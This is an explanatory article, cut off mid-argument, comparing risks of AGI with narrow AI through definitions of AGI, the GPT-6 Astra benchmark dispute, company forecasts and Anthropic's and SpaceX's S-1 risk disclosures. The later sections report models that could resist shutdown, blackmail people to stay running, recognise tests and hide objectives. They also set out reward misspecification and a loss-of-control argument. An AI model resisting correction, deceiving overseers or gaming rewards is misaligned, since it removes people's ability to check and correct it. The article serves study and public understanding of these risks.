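# Do the AGI Systems Companies Are Building Pose Different Risks from Narrow AI?

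## Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does one task or a small fixed set of tasks. Several companies say they are building AGI, and some of their leaders expect it within about three years. If they succeed, their systems might pose risks that narrow systems do not, or increase the risks that narrow systems already pose. Researchers disagree about which, partly because companies, researchers and legislators use "AGI" and "general-purpose" in different ways.

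### Narrow and general-purpose systems

The chess engine Stockfish and the credit-scoring models that banks use are both narrow AI. Stockfish takes a chess position and returns a move. It plays better than any person but does nothing else. A credit-scoring model takes facts about a loan applicant (income, debts, missed payments) and estimates the chance that the applicant will not repay. A bank that also wanted to detect forged signatures would have to train a new model.

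In *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay against building AGI, the physicist Aguirre (2025) distinguishes narrow AI by what people can predict about it. Nobody can predict a strong chess engine's next move, since anyone who could would be able to beat it, but its next output will predictably be a chess move. A narrow system's results may surprise its makers, but its scope and the kind of thing it does generally will not. A credit-scoring model may be inaccurate or unfair to one group of applicants, but the lender knows the error will appear in a score.

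General-purpose AI performs many different tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. The main example is large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them by adjusting billions of numbers in a network, called weights, so that the network gets better at predicting text. The text includes translations, computer programs, proofs and legal arguments, and a network can predict all of it well only if it acquires some ability at each. For this reason, Aguirre considers it misleading to call these models narrow, as some people do, on the grounds that they only predict words. Further training then rewards useful answers to many kinds of request. Aguirre adds that the scope and behaviour of such systems can be as unpredictable as their results, citing GPT-4, which turned out to have abilities that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw.

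Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are therefore no longer narrow, but people disagree about whether they are AGI. Comparing AGI with narrow AI involves three classes, and much of the available evidence comes from the middle one, general-purpose AI. An experiment on a current chatbot can show how general-purpose models differ from chess engines, but a separate argument is needed to establish whether AGI would differ from the chatbot in the same direction.

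### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists this definition alongside several competing ones in its briefing *AGI*. The definition requires both breadth of work and independence from human direction, and it measures breadth in economic terms. Economic value is a possible yardstick, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, see two faults in it. Some tasks that people associate with intelligence have no clear market value. A system also produces no economic value until somebody deploys it, so a model might be able to do most jobs while law or custom keeps it out of them.

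Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI". One axis is performance, measured against adults who have the skill in question. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The other axis is generality. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Stockfish is rated superhuman and narrow, and a system that was both superhuman and general would be a superintelligence. The team rated the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" and placed no general system at Competent or above. The chatbot rating is several model generations old, so it is a poor guide to present systems.

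Morris and colleagues judge that most earlier definitions of AGI fit the grid's Competent level, while OpenAI's Charter fits Exceptional, two rows higher. Two people can thus agree on everything a model does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues also did not settle the hard question of which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected a very high percentage short of 100. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, addresses the lack of empirical grounding with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

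A third approach borrows from intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities ("versatility") and its skill at them ("proficiency"). The paper uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage.

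That zero shows the weakness of a single total score. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights would let a system earn nine points for speed even though it can retain nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with 90 points and no lasting memory would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the score. They also warn about what they call capability contortions, in which developers use a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another, for instance by feeding a model very long documents because it cannot remember them.

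Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI without reference to money. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They also don't treat AGI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. They think an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, or run a cyber campaign against a power grid, could arrive before or after AGI.

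Definitions of superintelligence roughly agree that it is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is less clear. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. Such a system would far exceed a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult. A warning about "AGI" in Aguirre's sense may therefore concern systems that other authors would consider close to superintelligence.

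### Generality, capability and autonomy

Aguirre offers a second account, in which AGI stands for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wrote in early 2025 that existing systems might have one or two of these to a high degree, but that only people combined all three. He attributes both the value and the danger of AGI to this combination.

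Unlike the other two, autonomy is something developers can choose. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision separate from capability. They sort agents (AI systems that take sequences of actions towards a goal) by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that greater capability makes new ways of working possible but does not determine which ones people adopt. They distinguish six levels of autonomy and give examples of risks for each.

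| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Risks attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Existing risks only |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Grammar checker, search engine | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents; a recommender system for entertainment | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
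| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training against a chess-playing AI | Treating AI as human; rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads; a person guides or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Mass loss of jobs; society-wide ennui; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5. Agent | AI works fully autonomously | AI personal assistants (not yet available in 2023) | Misalignment; concentration of power |

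Morris and colleagues made these judgements in 2023 without measurements, and one has held up poorly. They expected the top level of autonomy to come with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and they assumed that a fully autonomous system would act as people intend without constant oversight and would consult them when needed. Developers have released largely autonomous systems without waiting for that. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, can install and troubleshoot software, research a topic or build a website largely on its own once given a goal, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

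The same team also sorted risks by capability. At every level below Expert AGI, including narrow systems, they expect harm to come mostly from what people do with AI. Expert AGI would disrupt the economy but make fewer plain mistakes. Most concerns about human extinction apply to the two highest levels of general AI, where a system that outperforms its operators across many tasks might deceive them to pursue a badly specified goal.

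Four familiar systems show how far the three dimensions come apart.

| System | Generality | Capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | One task: a protein's 3D structure from its amino-acid sequence | Above the world's top scientists at that task | Low: a researcher supplies the sequence and decides what to do with the result |
| Content-ranking algorithm | One task: the order of posts or videos for each user | Hard to rate; no person could do the job at that volume | High: nobody approves the individual rankings |
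| Chatbot | Wide | Uneven: strong on text and knowledge, weak on lasting memory | Low: it answers when a user writes |
| Coding agent | Wide, though people use it mainly for software | Strong at programming, uneven elsewhere | Fairly high: it writes, runs and corrects code over many steps |

Two of these placements differ from the previous table. Morris and colleagues put the recommender system at level 2, because a person opens the app, and give protein folding as an example at level 4, because the AI does the central part of the scientific work. They look at the interaction from the user's side. If autonomy instead means how much a system does without a person approving each step, the recommender system is more autonomous than AlphaFold, because it makes selections for very many people without anyone checking each one, while AlphaFold runs only when someone gives it a sequence. Studies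 of autonomy and harm can reach opposite results depending on which meaning they use.

The chatbot and the coding agent may well run on the same model. The developer gives the coding agent software tools and permission to use them, which increases its autonomy but doesn't change the model's generality. Of the four systems, the coding agent is the closest to Aguirre's combination.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

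OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The launch materials contain no formal claim that OpenAI has achieved AGI. Days before the launch, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

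Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, went further and announced that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave neither a definition nor additional evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-domain definition, replied that such announcements confuse the debate when nobody has first agreed on what the term means. He thinks Astra has made real progress in areas such as programming but still falls short of conventional definitions.

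Much of the argument depended on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in simple turn-based games without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two set-ups and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter set-up, which uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long histories. This second set-up also cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). At maximum reasoning effort in the second set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

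Many reports compare the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this is a mistake because Sol's figure came from the Standard set-up. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. The like-for-like gain, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. TNW also points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" reached 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best Standard score.

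Which score should count depends on what the test is for. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published some weeks before the launch, OpenAI argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. People playing the games remember too. ARC Prize replies in effect that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard conditions. A common interface is also fairer for comparing companies. For questions of risk, the adapter score may be more informative, because the model acts in the world together with its memory and tools.

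Neither score establishes whether Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize does not claim that it is. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life, and Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, one of the ten abilities on their scale. The Charter's test of outperforming people at most valuable work requires different evidence, which is mixed. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows. These success rates do not compare Astra with employees, but they show that it still fails many tasks.

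Independent results were less favorable than OpenAI's own. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that it fell in the ranking on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. In the same article, two Stanford researchers complained of "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test under slightly different conditions until the score peaks. Such complaints arose partly because OpenAI's draft announcement gave a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and the final version gave 99.9%. The two scores may simply come from different reasoning effort settings, since ARC Prize lists exactly these figures for two such settings.

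Newer models have appeared since. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking of Arena, a site where users vote blind between answers, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked seventh for front-end programming, just behind the original Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index that month. These rankings compare models with one another, so a new leader isn't evidence for or against AGI. It seems safest to treat all of these as frontier general-purpose models whose status as AGI remains open.

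### Three senses of "distinct risk"

The claim that AGI poses distinct risks can mean several things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The strongest version of the claim that AGI poses different risks is that it would cause harm through a mechanism that narrow systems lack. For example, it might deceive its operators in order to reach a badly specified goal, which would require a broad range of abilities. A chess engine cannot mislead its owner about its plans, because it has no information about the owner and can output only moves. Such claims are hard to test before AGI exists, but early forms of such deception in present-day models would be evidence for them.

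On a weaker reading, AGI's risks arise through the same mechanisms as those of narrow AI but on a larger scale. Recommender systems already carry a risk of manipulation, and AGI could automate whole influence campaigns. METR lists four severe risks of AGI: biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control (people losing the ability to correct or stop a system). It holds that all of them "could emerge from pre-AGI systems to lesser degrees". On this view, AGI's risks differ in degree, at least from those of the general-purpose models that precede it. That difference can still be decisive if the harm becomes too large for existing institutions to handle.

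On the remaining reading, the risk is a familiar one, such as wrong outputs, but the safeguard against it stops working. A lender can test a credit-scoring model on thousands of past applicants because it knows what goes in, what comes out and what a wrong answer looks like. Testers can't cover a general system's range of uses in the same way because, as Morris and colleagues observe, nobody can list all the tasks that a sufficiently general intelligence could perform.

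Each reading applies to two comparisons, one between narrow AI and today's general-purpose models and one between those models and AGI, and the answers can differ. For example, the testing problem arose with general-purpose models, so it sharply distinguishes them from a narrow system such as a credit-scoring model. On its own, though, it gives little reason to think that AGI would differ in kind from the models already in use.

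## The companies building AGI and the dates they give

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they are trying to build AGI. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft describe similar goals under other names, and several Chinese developers also aim for AGI. Most of the dates their leaders give fall before 2030, but the leaders do not all mean the same kind of system.

### Stated goals

Universities had a much larger part in the field a decade ago. In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published the first survey of AGI projects, by Seth Baum. He found 45 active projects, many of them academic, in 30 countries. He listed the three largest as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and counted 72 projects in 37 countries.

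Both surveys came before ChatGPT. Today's leading companies took the lead by training very large language models, which few university groups could afford. Anthropic alone spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026).

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and adds that the company wants to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. He would rather see superintelligence held by people in a decentralised way than controlled by a handful of companies. He expects the behaviour of advanced systems to become harder to predict, and foresees periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious problems with alignment (getting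 systems to pursue the aims people intend) before going further. He gives no date for any of this.

Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In September 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg launched an institute to explore how society might deploy such systems.

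Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. This definition includes autonomy as well as breadth and skill, so it is close to the combination that Aguirre considers dangerous. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. He reads Anthropic as arguing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

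Other companies are aiming directly for superintelligence. Meta renamed its AI research arm to emphasise this goal, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Microsoft set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced abilities that serve people. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, says that safe superintelligence is its only goal and only product. Amazon has said less about its aims, but it named the organisation that develops its Nova models "AGI".

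Elon Musk's xAI has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. In its *S-1/A*, an amended share prospectus from June 2026, SpaceX defines AI as technologies that let machines comprehend reality, show creativity, make critical decisions and act with growing autonomy. Few narrow systems would meet this definition. The prospectus's glossary has no entry for AGI or superintelligence. SpaceX calls its Grok models a core pillar of a mission to advance understanding of the universe. It is also developing a platform called Macrohard, with which it hopes to create a software company run entirely by AI.

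Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek says it exists to unravel the mystery of AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, which he called the final aim. Zhipu and Moonshot, two younger model developers, also say they are working towards AGI.

### What Hassabis and Legg have forecast

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal's magazine in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier estimates.

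Most of that disagreement arises because the outlets quoted him at different times. In December 2025 he said AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He gave the same range at Davos in January 2026, which put AGI between 2031 and 2036. A few months later, after Google's developer conference in May, he said at Stanford that he expected AGI around "2030 plus or minus a year". *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes both statements. The Wall Street Journal gave his earlier estimate as three to five years, which covers the same period as the Stanford remark. Between January and October, the middle of his range moved roughly four years earlier, from about mid-2033 to early 2029.

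Hassabis may also have changed his definition of AGI. In January he wanted a system with every cognitive capability people have, including the ability to invent a theory of physics as Einstein did or a new genre of art as Picasso did. He then added physical intelligence and said robotics was still far behind. In October he again spoke of the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Neither Kanchwala nor Tom's Guide mentions robotics in connection with the October forecast. If he no longer requires physical intelligence, the easier target accounts for some of the four years.

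In an April interview, he also said that current models lack continuous learning from new experience, memory across long tasks, and consistent reasoning. The first two gaps are consistent with the score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing long-term memories.

Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In late 2011 he wrote on his blog that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* reports that he still held this view in October 2023 and said he would not be surprised if it had not happened by the end of the decade. He repeated the figure in March 2024, December 2025 and September 2026. The last time, he also said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done.

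Legg's date has stayed the same, but his description of AGI has become more specific. In 2024 he described it loosely as a system with the kinds of mental ability that people have and perhaps others, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). By December 2025 his 50% estimate was for "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and expects it three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Under his proposed test for minimal AGI, a system would have to pass every typical human cognitive task, and then teams of people with full access to its details would have to search for months without finding a weak point.

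Hassabis and Legg therefore agree much less than the headlines suggest. Hassabis's Einstein Test is comparable to Legg's full AGI, which by Legg's estimates would arrive between about 2031 and 2034. That is two to six years after the date Hassabis now gives, even though they co-founded the same laboratory and presumably see much of the same internal evidence.

### Why the dates cannot be compared directly

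OpenAI has set a different kind of goal, which is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman announced it in October 2025 and said the company might fail to meet it. Such a system would do one occupation's work, so it might not meet the much broader definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI also has some control over whether it meets the target, since it can direct staff and computing power towards it.

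The table sets the companies' forecasts beside one another. The years in brackets convert phrases such as "two to three years" into dates.

| Company and speaker | Term | Meaning | Recent forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | Automated AI researcher | A system that does AI research itself | Target: March 2028 | September 2024, for superintelligence: possibly "a few thousand days" |
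| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | AGI | All human cognitive capabilities | October 2026: two to three years (2028–2029) | January 2026: five to ten years (2031–2036) |
| Google DeepMind (Legg) | Minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks most people typically perform | September 2026: 50% by 2028 | Late 2011, for human-level AI: 50% by 2028 |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to work alone for long periods | January 2026: possibly one to two years (2027–2028) | January 2025, for AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks: two to three years (2027–2028) |
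| xAI (Musk) | AI smarter than any person | Exceeds the smartest individual | January 2026: end of 2026 or 2027 | April 2024: probably 2025, or within two years |
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | No fixed term | Learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | November 2025: five to twenty years (2030–2045) | None |

Only Legg states a probability. His forecast leaves a 50% chance that minimal AGI will arrive later or not at all, so its absence in 2030 would not prove him wrong. Hassabis gives a range of years but no probability, so it is unclear whether he considers AGI by 2029 likely or nearly certain. Amodei speaks of what is possible, and "as little as one to two years" allows for a much longer wait.

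The forecasts also concern when a laboratory first has such a system, which may be long before it changes ordinary work. In 2024, Legg expected AGI soon but thought its practical deployment was "decades away". He argued that costs would first have to fall and robotics would have to mature. The date of the first system matters for the risk of a model escaping from its developer's computers, while the date of deployment matters more for the risk of mass unemployment.

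Even forecasts by the same person can be hard to compare. Amodei's January 2025 forecast was about almost all tasks, which might include physical work, whereas his definition of powerful AI is about intellectual work that a system can do through a computer. His two forecasts give the same years, but his view of progress may still have changed.

### Forecasts from outside the companies

Surveys of researchers have given later dates. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. In the group's survey a year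 earlier, the date was 2060.

The definition explains part of the gap between 2047 and the companies' dates. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, and "more cheaply" adds an economic test that neither Hassabis nor Legg applies. The wording of the question mattered even more. When researchers were asked about the full automation of every occupation, their combined estimate was 2116, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. They may have been thinking about adoption in one case and ability in the other, or they may not have had settled views. The survey also predates three years of rapid progress, so it is weak evidence about what researchers believe now.

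Definitions also affect the dates on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. It has separate questions for a "weakly general" system and for a more complete one. The second requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and forecasters have put the more complete system several years after the first.

Some outsiders also expect AGI soon. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by about the end of the year. The group chose 2027 as the most likely single year, though several members expected the events somewhat later. Marcus shares the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January but thinks nobody will build such a system this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos.

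The outside forecasts span a wider range than the companies' own. They make it hard to treat a date around 2028 as the agreed view of informed people, though they don't show that the companies are wrong.

### Incentives

Companies that need very large sums have a reason to predict rapid progress, because such sums are easier to justify if much more capable systems are close. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), SpaceX told investors that AI accounted for $26.5 trillion of a possible $28.5 trillion market for its products. It had lost $4.9 billion the year before. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concludes that the company's share offering depended more on expectations of growth and investors' deference to Musk than on its existing business. OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation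 of $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic expects to spend at least $265.6 billion on computing in the coming years.

A company may also want to influence governments. Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Critics in Silicon Valley say Amodei exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes others who think he wants to slow AI progress and shut out competitors. Amodei replies that his concerns are genuine, that people can already verify some of them, and that time will show whether he is right about the rest. He has called himself one of the most bullish people about how fast AI will improve, and both his warnings and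 his business plan depend on that belief.

Other incentives favour later or vaguer dates. A company that says AGI will arrive in two years invites regulation within two years. Hassabis opposes writing rules before people understand the technology better, and told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Fear of lawsuits also encourages caution, at least in writing, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while Musk faces little penalty for being wrong about AGI on stage. He said at Davos in January 2026 that building AI data centres in space was "a no-brainer" and would be the cheapest option within two to three years. Three months later, SpaceX told prospective investors that the plan relied on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable, according to CNA's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially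 viable*.

An incentive does not make a forecast false, and the record of past forecasts is a better guide. Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably surpass the smartest person in 2025, but in January 2026 Hassabis still considered existing systems "nowhere near" the highest levels of human creativity. Legg published his 2028 date in 2011, years before Google bought DeepMind and before the present investment boom, so neither can explain it. His forecast therefore deserves somewhat more weight, although it cannot be tested yet.

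### What Anthropic and SpaceX tell investors

Before selling shares to the American public, companies must describe the risks to their business in a registration statement called an S-1. Anthropic's S-1, made public on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) devotes 38 pages to risks, according to its contents page. Long lists of risks are normal in these documents, so the page counts prove little and the kinds of risk are more informative.

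Some of Anthropic's warnings concern familiar harms on a larger scale. The company expects economic disruption like that of earlier technologies but "greater in magnitude", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also expects people to misuse AI for cyberattacks and weapons. Anthropic writes that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

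Other passages in Anthropic's IPO filing describe behaviour that a credit-scoring model could not produce. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic tells investors that its models could resist being shut down and might blackmail people to stay in operation. The company attributes the danger of harmful independent action to misalignment, badly specified objectives and self-preserving behaviour.

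Anthropic also concedes that its safeguards may work less well as models improve. In a draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained, it called models' possible awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). In the public version, Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also points out that the company relies on its own models for a growing share of its code and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could introduce flaws into the training of later ones. CBS News quotes Anthropic as calling such inherited flaws "difficult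 to detect or remediate".

Anthropic gives the gravest warning, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from "sufficiently advanced" systems, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them, if they are replicated, or if they operate with a high degree of autonomy. A system could meet these conditions without satisfying any particular definition of AGI.

Readers disagree about whether Anthropic overstates or understates the danger. The Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Zvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to sound like a normal company. The law also affects the wording, because listing risk factors protects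 a company against later lawsuits. Listing an outcome does not mean that the company expects it.

For these reasons the filing cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei's personal estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is between 10% and 25%. The concessions about testing seem more useful as evidence, because a company that sells itself on safety gains little by telling customers that it cannot fully check its own models. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, though Anthropic said separately that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

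The AI risks that journalists found in SpaceX's filing are mostly more conventional. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt* (2026) reports the company's warning that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexualised images made with Grok, including images of children. PC Gamer reports that SpaceX also listed Grok's "spicy" modes as a risk. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) adds the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York to these risks. A narrow image generator could cause much of the same harm and attract many of the same investigations.

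But Anthropic and SpaceX both develop frontier general-purpose models, so the type of technology alone can't explain why their disclosures differ. Anthropic has built its reputation on warning about AI, and its models are nearly its whole business, while SpaceX also has to describe its rockets and satellites. OpenAI would be a useful third case, but it has delayed its plans to go public, according to Nairametrics, and is raising private money instead.

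## The view that AGI brings new kinds of risk

Anthropic's warning to investors that its models could resist shutdown follows an argument older than large language models. The argument is that a system pursuing aims across many domains has reasons to avoid correction and may find the means, while a narrow system has neither. People who expect new kinds of risk from AGI often add an argument about power that applies even if every machine obeys. If AI could replace people in nearly all work, rulers and firms would no longer need most people's cooperation.

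### Five steps to loss of control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a well-known version of the argument in 2021. His six premises run from the feasibility of powerful agents to an existential catastrophe, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates them in order to criticise them. A shorter version has five steps:

1. Developers aim to build systems that are capable, general and autonomous.
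2. Training can give such systems aims that nobody intended.
3. Many different aims are easier to achieve if the system avoids correction.
4. A capable enough system could succeed in avoiding it.
5. People might be unable to reverse the result.

Every step has to hold, so someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance.

The companies building AGI want systems that can act on their own across many kinds of tasks, since such systems could do most paid work. By contrast, the developers of Stockfish, a chess engine, want it to play better chess, and they would gain nothing by giving it an email account or a bank card. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, add that competition between companies and between states favours agents that need less supervision.

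Developers could choose to stop, and stopping may be in their interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no state gains by racing, because the race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. They allow that racing may make sense for a state that is certain its rival will race, but they think such certainty is implausible. A state can still act on a mistaken belief about its rival. Developers already sell agents that run on general-purpose models, so this step in the argument is hard to dispute.

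The claim about unintended aims is more contentious. Developers reward behaviour they can measure, and the measure can differ from what they want (reward misspecification). In one case Thorstad recounts, developers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. The system learned to stand the red brick on end instead. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong aim, because several aims may produce the same behaviour in training (goal misgeneralisation). An agent that learned to open chests with keys also acquired the aim of collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

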